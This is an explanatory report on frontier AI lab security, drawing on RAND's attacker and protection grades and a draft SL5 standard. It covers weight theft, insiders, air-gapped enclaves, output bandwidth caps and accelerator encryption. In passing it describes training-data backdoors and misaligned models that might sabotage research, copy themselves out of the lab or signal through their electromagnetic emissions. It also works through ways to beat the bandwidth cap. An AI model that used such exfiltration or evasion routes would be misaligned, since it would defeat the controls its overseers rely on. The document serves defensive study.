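# Security of Frontier AI Labs: State Attackers, Insiders, and Threats Driven by Job Loss, Geopolitics and Religion

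## What an AI lab has to protect and how threats to it are described

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops AI models at or near the highest current capability. Lab security is the work of stopping people from stealing, altering or destroying what the lab holds, and from harming or pressuring the people who work there. Its vocabulary comes mostly from computer security, which has terms for the ways information can be harmed, and military threat assessment, which has terms for the people who might do the harm. Both sets of terms predate today's AI companies and fit some parts of lab security better than others.

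### What a lab holds

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), because they are the product of everything that went into making the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs little besides the weights. Running the model takes computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of parts that the numbers fit into, but might be able to infer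 it from the weights. The stolen copy runs without the restrictions and monitoring that the lab applies to its customers. An attacker who could alter the lab's own copy of the weights unnoticed would influence the answers that every user gets.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. They may sit in code, in documents or in researchers' heads, and an attacker would gain little by trying to destroy an insight that a dozen people remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that stolen insights help a thief build models, possibly over several generations, whereas stolen weights provide one model to use. The paper cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every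 eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, per year. A rival who obtained a full year of a lab's unpublished insights could therefore in principle do with its existing chips what would otherwise take almost three times as many. The rival would still need the chips, data and engineers, and without them could do little except sell the secret to somebody better equipped.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) divides the data a lab has to protect into a model's inputs and its outputs. (SL5 is RAND's highest grade of protection, meant to hold against a leading state's top-priority operations.) Labs scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a stolen copy is often less valuable than one might expect. An attacker could gain a great deal by planting material in the data to degrade the model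 or give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Someone who collects enough of a model's outputs can train another model on them, a practice called distillation, and so copy some of the original's abilities without access to its weights.

Labs also have to protect their computing sites, the buildings full of AI chips where they train and run their models. An attacker who gets inside one is physically close to the weights while they are in use. Damaging a site would delay the lab's work, which may be all a rival wants. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to acquire the most advanced AI "or prevent rivals from doing so".

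Finally, staff carry both knowledge and credentials, so an attacker who recruits one person may get both. An attacker who injures or frightens staff causes lost work and resignations, and perhaps gains publicity. Thiergart and colleagues list models, research and software, and inputs and outputs as critical assets. They leave out buildings and people, which their draft treats as routes to those assets. That is sensible for a standard about protecting AI systems, but it is poorly suited to describing an attacker who wants to hurt an executive, because the person is then the target and there may be no file involved.

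### Three ways for information to fail

Security engineers sort harm to information into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The official US definitions are in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality is lost when someone discloses information without authorisation, integrity when someone modifies or destroys it without authorisation, and availability when something disrupts access to the information or use of it.

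OpenAI lost confidential information in early 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of a New York Times story, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI, so the leak involved insights but no weights. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but not the public, who learned of the breach from the press more than a year later. Fortune (2024) reported that the hacker had no suspected tie to a foreign government. Weights have also leaked from other companies. RAND knew of one clear leak of a model that was among the best at the time, and of a second that arguably qualifies, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and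 a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND described such a leak as irreversible; copies cannot be recalled from the internet.

An attacker can compromise a model's integrity without stealing anything. Suppose someone plants doctored documents on web pages that a lab later gathers for training, and the finished model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that labs hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it has passed automated checks and human review. They also concede that reliably detecting such material is an open research problem, and that the best available methods fail against sophisticated adversaries.

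Availability is simpler. If sabotage of the power supply stops a training run for a month, the lab falls a month behind, even though no secrets have leaked and every backup is intact.

NIST rates the potential impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, as low, moderate or high. These ratings often differ for the same information. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's sensor data is rated "not applicable" for confidentiality but high for integrity and availability. The weights of a model that a company has already published are rather similar. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of such a model, but anyone downloading it still has an interest in getting the genuine file. For unreleased weights, confidentiality matters a great deal. When one system holds several kinds of information, NIST gives it the highest rating that any of them has, so a researcher's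 laptop that holds both routine documents and a training recipe gets the recipe's rating.

Published work on lab security has focused mostly on confidentiality. RAND limited its 2024 report to the theft of weights and explicitly excluded integrity and availability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limited their work on insights in much the same way. Thiergart and colleagues cover all three, but their document is a version 0.1. Labs currently have much fuller public guidance on preventing espionage than on preventing sabotage.

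### Capability, access and motive

Defence analysts have a saying that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough (2016), in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on Cold War disarmament, where it reads:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer's formula multiplies its two factors, so the threat is zero if either factor is zero, and a country can remove a threat by removing either the weapons or the wish to use them. The popular version drops the words "perception" and "estimated", which show that the formula describes what a defender believes. A defender can be wrong about both factors.

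Labs have good reason to add a third factor, access. Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012), in *Cyber Threat Metrics*, a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describe a threat by its willingness and its ability, and list access as one element of ability. They mean by it the power to place someone inside a restricted system, whether through a group member who already has privileges, through the blackmail of a bystander, or through a badly protected network. Pulling access out as a factor of its own makes sense for a lab because the person who has it is so often not the person with the skill or the grudge. That leaves three things to ask about any threat:

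- **Capability:** does the attacker have the skill, people, money and time for this particular act?
- **Access:** is there a way to reach the target, physically, over a network or through a person?
- **Motive:** does the attacker want the result enough to accept the cost?

This is a checklist, not a set of scores to multiply, and reasonable people combine the answers differently. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, in *How Do You Assess Your Organization’s Cyber Threat Level?*, use a slightly different trio of capability, intent and targeting (how narrowly and persistently the attacker pursues one organisation). Their example is an extremist group that scores three out of five on capability, five on intent and four on targeting. An organisation might go by the highest score and prepare for a level-five adversary, or go by the lowest and prepare for level three. The logic of multiplication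 favours using the lowest score, since the weakest factor limits what the group can do now, but a reason to use the highest is that weak factors can grow.

Singer's product is zero for a state that has a formidable intelligence service but currently no reason to attack a given lab. This should not reassure the lab much, because a government can change its mind in a week, whereas secure buildings and specialised hardware take years. Thiergart and colleagues devoted their first draft to the measures that take longest for this reason. Capable states also acquire access before they have a use for it. The operations that Thiergart and colleagues plan against can draw on "access developed over decades", and Bodeau and colleagues describe adversaries who keep a quiet presence in an organisation's systems so that they can do damage later. If a lab waits for signs of a motive, the other two factors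 may already be in place.

The next case is a furious individual with no technical skill, who has ample motive but seems to have almost no ability to copy the weights. That person could still follow an employee home, which takes no knowledge of computers. Mateski and colleagues account for this by separating "cyber" knowledge from "kinetic" knowledge, which concerns physical systems. They add that even the least capable attacker can sometimes achieve what the most capable one could, through luck, good timing or an unprotected weakness. They are less convincing when they assume that attackers working alone will not have high intensity because such people are unlikely to sacrifice themselves, since this rules out the furious individual.

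A contented employee who is being blackmailed is the hardest of these cases for any scheme that scores people one at a time. She likes her job and has no wish to harm the company, but she has access. The blackmailer supplies the motive and any capability the plan requires beyond her own. Together they pose a serious threat, though neither would pose much of one alone. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), attributes deliberate insider harm to personal benefit or personal grievance, and she fits neither description very well. A lab that watches its staff only for resentment or greed would miss her.

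Mateski and colleagues define a threat as a person or organisation that intends harm, which does not easily cover AI models. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat. Such a model would have access by design, and might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. Their draft does not discuss whether "motive" is the right word for what drives it.

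### Theft, sabotage, coercion and intimidation

People use "attack on an AI lab" for acts that have little in common. When someone steals information, the lab still has it, so it may not notice the theft for months, or ever. CISA lists espionage separately from theft, but for a lab the two largely coincide. Both break confidentiality, and they differ mainly in who wants the material and how covertly they get it. Sabotage is deliberate harm to physical or virtual infrastructure, and it breaks integrity or availability. A fire is obvious, but a small change to a training run might look like a failed experiment.

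Coercion and intimidation both work by frightening people, but only coercion demands a particular act. Someone who threatens an engineer to get a password is coercing her, and if it succeeds, a theft or an act of sabotage follows. Someone who sends threats to a researcher's home to make him and his colleagues afraid to continue their work is intimidating them. The three headings of information security don't cover intimidation, because every file may still be secret, accurate and available after the threat. CISA does better by classing threats, and other conduct that creates an intimidating environment, as a form of violence. It is writing about co-workers and associates, but the description applies equally to strangers.

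Protecting model weights and protecting staff require different measures. Encryption can help protect the weights from theft, but a researcher who receives threats at home may need a guard.

### How the subject arose

Concern about lab security slightly predates the current generation of chatbots. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, predicted on the Effective Altruism Forum that leading AI projects would face increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks, from states and others, aimed at their intellectual property. They feared that a careless or malicious thief might be the first to deploy a very powerful system, and that theft would intensify any race between developers and leave less time for safety work. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without finding one. They guessed that the whole field of catastrophic-risk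 reduction then had room for three to fifteen such people.

Labs published most of their methods at the time, so there was arguably little to steal. That became less true as labs began to withhold their best models. By 2022, writers on the same forum were arguing that the companies supplying labs with chips and software would also be targets.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the US government (American National Standards Institute, 2023). One of them, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to invest in safeguards against hackers and insiders to protect unreleased model weights. The commitment did not specify how strong the safeguards had to be or which attackers they had to withstand.

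RAND tried to supply that missing scale. After an interim report in 2023, it published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defines five grades of attacker with five matching grades of protection. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues turned the top grade into a draft standard, with the aim of making it achievable by 2028 or 2029. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to research ideas that July. Physical attacks and espionage cases in the same year provided events to compare with the forecasts. RAND's two reports are far more relevant to the espionage than to the violence because they are about theft.

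## Grades of attacker and grades of protection

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, grades operations rather than the people or countries behind them. The grades run from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). Each grade describes a team, and an operation belongs in that grade if it is roughly as capable as the team. An intelligence service's routine operation against one company and its top-priority operation against another get different grades. An untargeted attack gets a fairly low grade, even if a famous hacker group launches it.

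| Grade | Name | Comparable team | Time | Budget | What the team starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (an insider has far less) | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
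| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | All of that, plus access developed over decades |

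OC3 is an awkward grade because it combines insiders with teams of outside professionals. A disgruntled researcher has no team and little money, but can already reach things that ten outside professionals would need months to reach. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either costs about the same, though it concedes that the necessary measures only partly overlap.

The state budgets look surprisingly small. Ten million dollars split among 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would hardly cover their salaries. The figure makes more sense if the state is reusing tools and infrastructure it has already paid for, which is why RAND warns against judging an attack by what it would cost to mount from scratch. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about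 most.

### The five levels of protection

Security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to the attacker grades, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. For each level, RAND gives a definition that names the attacker and a benchmark that lists the minimum measures experts thought a system would need.

A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and a company gets much of this protection by using modern platforms and cloud providers. A system at SL2 can likely stop most professional opportunists. SL2 consists mainly of ordinary best practice applied everywhere, and the lab also keeps its weights on a limited number of monitored systems. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

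SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders. The lab cuts the number of people who can access the weights and requires those who still can to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. It also needs two independent layers of security, because it assumes an attacker will have unexpected access or abilities. SL4 can likely stop most standard state operations. The lab no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and it needs four independent layers of security.

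RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. SL5 requires eight layers of security, and the model must be stored on a completely isolated network except when it is in production use. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve it.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover fairly conventional computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system, for instance through a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth category is specific to AI and includes distillation. The sixth, "nontrivial access to data or networks", includes eavesdropping. Physical access is the largest category, with seven vectors, including armed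 break-in and military takeover. Supply-chain attacks reach the lab through its vendors, equipment or borrowed code. The last category, human intelligence, includes bribery and extortion.

RAND listed a vector if it found a successful real-world use of it, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector nascent but likely, or if several of them vouched for uses that were not public. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 vectors. The list leaves out attacks that are unlikely to help anyone steal weights, such as planting bad training data.

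RAND then asked its experts how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, each step up adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. The experts gave estimates, saw the tentative results, commented again and then argued in person at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the organisers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. They are not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND discarded any claim that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a grade of attacker could not do something that such attackers had repeatedly done.

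Scores can rise differently for different attack vectors, as zero-days and candidate placement show. A zero-day is a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has found yet. Candidate placement means getting one's own person hired.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
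| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A lone professional has a 20 to 40 percent chance with a zero-day, and a crime syndicate has 60 to 80 percent. For candidate placement, the chance is at most 20 percent for everyone short of a state, 40 to 60 percent for a standard state operation, and above 80 percent for a top-priority one. This is presumably because a few clever people can find a flaw in a few months, while a convincing applicant needs an organisation's backing and a lot of patience.

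These scores largely determine which measures go into each level. A defence against a vector is first included at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1. Defences against zero-days therefore start at SL2, and defences against planted candidates start at SL4. By the published scores, nine vectors (eight according to RAND's text) are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach of at least one state grade. A company that has worried only about criminals may never have considered these vectors.

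A score of 5 means that a state has a better than 80 percent chance of getting a real step closer to the weights, though several more steps may remain before it gets them. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection, so a well-protected lab should do better than the scores suggest. The scores also allow for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. Armed break-in gets a 2 for OC4, which could mean that most intelligence services can't do it or that they wouldn't dare. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, and the difference matters a lot to a lab trying to work out what would happen if relations between two countries collapsed.

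### What it means to be at a level

A security level describes protection against a particular grade of attacker. A lab at SL3 can probably hold off OC3 operations, but that implies very little about how it would fare against an OC4 operation. RAND leaves the question of whether SL3 is enough to whoever judges how dangerous the model is. It describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but says they still lean towards prescription because they tie each level to specific measures. RAND's 2026 extension of the framework to research ideas is meant to be descriptive instead.

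A lab's security level depends on its weakest point. Excellent protection against hackers does not make up for a door that anybody can walk through, and a single badly protected copy of the weights leaves them exposed however well the other copies are guarded. RAND also mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign and wants to stay hidden. Where the local intelligence service is prepared to act against companies on its own soil, securing the weights is significantly harder than the levels imply.

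The link between the benchmarks and the definitions rests on expert judgment. RAND gives hundreds of examples of attacks that worked against real organisations, including US intelligence agencies and Google. These are good evidence that the attack vectors exist, but not that the SL4 measures would stop an OC4 operation, and there is no public record of a system built to that benchmark withstanding one. Such a record would be hard to compile. Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, so a lab that has seen no breach may have missed one. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

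### The experts' disagreement over SL4 and SL5

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They differed over details at SL3, where some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures were already enough to secure the weights against every attacker, including the most capable states. Others thought that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

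SL5 is worth building only if the truth lies between the two extremes of expert opinion, as RAND's benchmarks assume. If SL3 is enough, the additional layers are a waste of money. If nothing is enough against a top-priority operation, they are also a waste of money against that operation, although SL4 measures might still stop more routine ones. Some of the disagreement may come from secrecy, since experts who have worked on state operations know of cases that the others have never heard of. This is a guess, because RAND does not break the opinions down by profession.

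The most controversial measures were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Experts disagreed just as strongly about capping the rate at which data can leave systems that hold weights. Some considered the cap extremely useful, with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Experts overwhelmingly agreed that labs need modern, well-run security foundations and should adopt confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a computer is processing it. In mid-2024, RAND considered that technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

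Opinions on feasibility followed a similar pattern, varying relatively little for conventional hacking but a great deal for physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and state attackers generally. So the score of 4 for a crime syndicate with a zero-day is fairly reliable. The 3 for candidate placement by a state could reflect either a shared view that the odds are about even or a compromise between people who thought it easy and people who thought it very hard.

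### Attackers who use AI

RAND estimated feasibility as of 2024 and marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: the five AI-specific ones, social engineering (tricking people) and password cracking. It did not mark the discovery of zero-days, which now looks like an oversight. By November 2026 major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributed the faster finding and fixing to AI. Attackers can run the same searches, though at that point officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

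Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked" rise in attacks across sectors as attackers increasingly delegate work to machines, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers were using software designed for testing an organisation's own defences, and running it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, dates the rise from September. The weaknesses involved were not new, and the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability and made enough noise to be easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

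The FBI put more weight on skill. In a November alert, carried in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the bureau wrote that one such tool lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, whereas RAND's OC2 attacker, a lone professional, has several weeks. The tool's developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

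On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. It named no culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The warning therefore shows that such attacks are common, but it does little to identify the grade of attacker behind them.

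The two agencies' accounts are compatible, because a tool can offer little to a competent criminal and still greatly increase what a beginner can do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that classifying attackers by their past capability may no longer be reliable.

That is a problem for RAND's grades, though the definitions are fairly robust. A beginner with $1,000 and an AI system that does the work of ten professionals could be graded in two ways. He is OC1 if graded by his people and money, in which case the OC1 column of the feasibility scores is out of date. If he is graded by what his operation can achieve, he is OC3 and the scores don't need to change, but there are now far more OC3 attackers than the label "cybercrime syndicates" suggests. RAND's wording fits the second reading better, since it grades an operation by the team it is comparable to, but under either reading a lab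 can no longer assume that lone amateurs are weak.

The benchmarks are more likely to become outdated. Each security level is defined by the grade of attacker it should protect against, and its benchmarks are the measures that experts in 2024 thought would provide that protection. If OC3 attackers have improved since then, a lab that met the SL3 benchmarks in 2024 and has changed nothing may no longer be at SL3.

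Automation also increases the number of attempts, while RAND's scores describe a single operation. Suppose each OC2 attacker has a 20 percent chance of succeeding with a zero-day, the bottom of the range. If ten of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. The true figure is lower because real attempts against the same lab are not independent, and a defence that defeats one attacker will often defeat the next. Still, a lab facing hundreds of attempts is at greater risk than one facing three.

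The lower levels seem to be adequate so far. SL2 consists mostly of the good practice that, in the NCSC's view, would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's attacks. This may not last, because two AI models have since solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported the result on 1 December, and the NCSC called it "a significant step up in cyber capability".

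AI has probably not helped attackers equally with every vector. Software that probes networks does little to help someone break into a guarded building or get an agent through a year of job interviews and vetting. The zero-day scores for OC1 and OC2 need to be reassessed, but it would be odd to raise the OC1 score for candidate placement because of the autumn's attacks.

States are improving as well. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports an NCSC forecast that, up to 2027, only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own offensive AI models, while everyone else would rely on off-the-shelf ones. If that is right, the gap between a crime syndicate and a leading state need not shrink. The state also keeps its legal cover, its power to intercept communications and the access it has built up over decades, which criminals cannot get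 from an AI model.

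## What protection against a leading state would require

RAND's SL5 benchmark lists the measures a system would need to have a plausible chance of withstanding a leading state's top-priority operation, but the list isn't detailed enough to build a data centre from. Thiergart and colleagues have begun turning it into requirements that an engineer could follow. They wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that started in March 2025 and draws on about 100 engineers and security specialists from labs, government and data-centre companies.

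The draft, which Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls in ten families. A control is a single security requirement, such as a rule that two people must approve a certain action. Nearly all the controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls for information systems, and the draft adds whatever else SL5 would need. It covers only the parts of the eventual standard that take longest to put in place, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. If these are ready by the target of 2028 or 2029, a lab should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. On the present path, labs will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

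The draft is intended mainly for a lab on the verge of automating AI research. Such a lab would get more value from using its best model for its own research than from selling access to it. This makes the draft's most drastic requirement, cutting the model off from the internet, a little less drastic. A company can't isolate a model that has hundreds of millions of customers, but it might isolate one it uses mostly internally.

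### Isolated networks

All work on a protected model takes place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Intruders can't reach it over the internet, which rules out most ordinary hacking. Some attackers will still get in, since RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 attack vectors. Thiergart and colleagues therefore put a second barrier inside the first.

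The network contains smaller isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, and only systems inside an enclave may access the weights directly. Work that needs direct access includes training the model, running it, fine-tuning it and studying its internal workings. Any program that can read the weights could in principle copy them, so the lab has to test every program and sign it cryptographically before it enters an enclave. Less thoroughly tested code, including code that AI models write for their own experiments, runs elsewhere on the network in confined environments with few privileges.

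The rule defends against malicious software and against a researcher's hijacked computer. It would also slow down researchers who study a model's internals. They usually work interactively, using each result to decide what to try next, but the draft bans interactive coding inside enclaves, so they would have to wait for each new piece of code to be tested and signed.

### A cap on how fast data can leave

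A model in an enclave is useless unless it can send data out, so Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that physically limits the rate of outgoing data. The limit should hold even if an attacker has beaten every other defence undetected. It relies on the weights being very large and the model's useful answers being small.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, which is about right for a trillion numbers of two bytes each. That is 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. The time to copy the file is its size divided by the speed of the link:

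- At 1 gigabit per second: 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^9 = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
- At 1 megabit per second: 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^6 = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A thief could steal the model overnight over the faster link. Over the slower one, the theft would take half a year and use the whole link, and somebody would presumably notice that no legitimate answers were getting through. A thief who used only a tenth of the link to avoid notice would need about five years, and by then the model would be largely obsolete.

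If a token of text takes up four bytes, a link of one megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for a thousand AI agents writing 31 tokens per second each. It would be far too slow for a popular chatbot or for video. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's reasoning from its responses before they cross the boundary, or by moving data-heavy systems into the enclave. They concede that the cap stops working if the outputs a lab needs are not much smaller than the model. They do not specify a limit, so the speeds above are only illustrative.

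The cap does not protect small secrets. A 50-kilobyte document describing how to train the model would cross the slow link in less than half a second, and an encryption key would take far less. The cap also does not prevent distillation, because the slow link can carry about 2.7 billion tokens of output per day at full capacity. Other measures have to stop those tokens from leaving the outer network.

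A thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which might make the model perform slightly worse but would cut the transfer to 46 days. If two enclaves held the same model, an attacker could take half of the compressed copy from each and finish in 23 days. Compressing the weights first would mean running unapproved software inside the enclave, so the cap's effectiveness also depends on the code-signing rule. The cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, which is a real possibility because, under the draft, transfers too large for the cap go by encrypted physical media.

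Finally, the cap limits only outgoing data, so it would not stop an attacker from sending data in to alter the model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and models with hidden loyalties, proposes separate levels of protection against tampering, matched to RAND's grades of attacker up to the highest. Separate levels seem sensible, because a lab with an excellent cap might still not know whether someone had changed its weights.

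### Buildings and leaked signals

The building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US standard for rooms where people handle the government's most sensitive secrets. Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones, where staff may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Anyone who uses the isolated network must work in a Red Zone, even in an ordinary city office.

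The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, soundproofed against eavesdroppers and without windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from following an employee in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned because they could carry information out. Motion sensors cover the inside, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. The 5-minute limit presumably applies to a hall of running servers.

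A lab concerned only about the theft of weights and keys can apply less of ICD 705 than one also concerned about sabotage or the theft of research ideas. The draft doesn't specify which parts each lab would apply. Thiergart and colleagues also think the directive may need updating for AI data centres.

TEMPEST is the US government's name for protection against signals that equipment leaks by accident. A working computer gives off radio waves and draws a varying amount of power, and a well-equipped attacker nearby can sometimes recover information from either. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding and dedicated equipment to smooth the power supply. The machines that process the weights also go into shielded cabinets, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues give a second reason for the cabinets,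 which is that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying its own emissions. They are unsure whether the cabinets need the full 100 decibels.

The draft requires cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone to run through hardened or alarmed conduits, even if the traffic is encrypted. Government facilities must do this only for unencrypted traffic.

### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

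A lab can easily encrypt weights on a disk, but it has to decrypt them for use because the accelerators (the specialised chips that do most of an AI model's computation) need readable numbers. In an ordinary server, the main processor manages the accelerators' data, so an attacker who controls the main processor may be able to read the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators whose security doesn't depend on the rest of the machine. Each would carry an identity key from the factory and use it to prove that it is genuine and runs authorised firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. It would receive the encrypted weights only after providing this proof. It would then block the main processor from its memory, decrypt the weights, do the computation, and encrypt anything confidential before restoring access. Accelerators would also encrypt the data they send each other,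 in case someone taps the connections.

This would defeat an attacker with complete control of the server's ordinary software. But the weights are still readable inside the accelerator while it computes, so an attacker with physical access might open the chip to read them. The draft requires accelerators to detect tampering and suggests they could respond by erasing their secrets.

No commercial accelerator that Thiergart and colleagues discuss does all this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the main processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial manufacturers do not design against physical attacks. SL5 would need protection built into the accelerator itself. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes this approach as well as the alternative of extending protection to the accelerator from the main processor.

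A subtler gap is that a compromised server might combine approved operations, each harmless alone, to extract the weights a piece at a time. For example, it might use one operation to select part of a large array and another to write that part to the output. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or the lab could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that those leak nothing, which is more work but doesn't require the manufacturer's help.

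Most of the other features do require the manufacturer's help. Designers have to settle them before sending a chip's final design to the factory, so a customer who asks later has to wait for the next generation. This is a large part of why the draft appeared in 2026 for a goal in 2028 or 2029.

### Two-person rules and vetting

The draft requires at least two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, and only staff with the highest of five sensitivity levels may enter without an escort. Two people must also approve important operations on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest level. The lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act without the other. A bribed or blackmailed employee, or an outsider with one person's stolen credentials, could then do little alone. Two employees working together could still defeat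 the rule, but changing the pairs regularly makes that harder to arrange.

Vetting is the defence against planted candidates. Every employee would fill in a private version of the form that applicants for US security clearances complete. At the two highest levels, the lab would also interview the employee and their referees. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

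A company can vet candidates only against sources it may lawfully consult. A foreign intelligence service that spends two years on a false background will make sure those sources show nothing suspicious, and any evidence against the candidate may be in files that only another intelligence service can see. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearance and leave open whether it is good enough. Part of their case for the two-person rule is that vetting will miss people.

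### Control of suppliers

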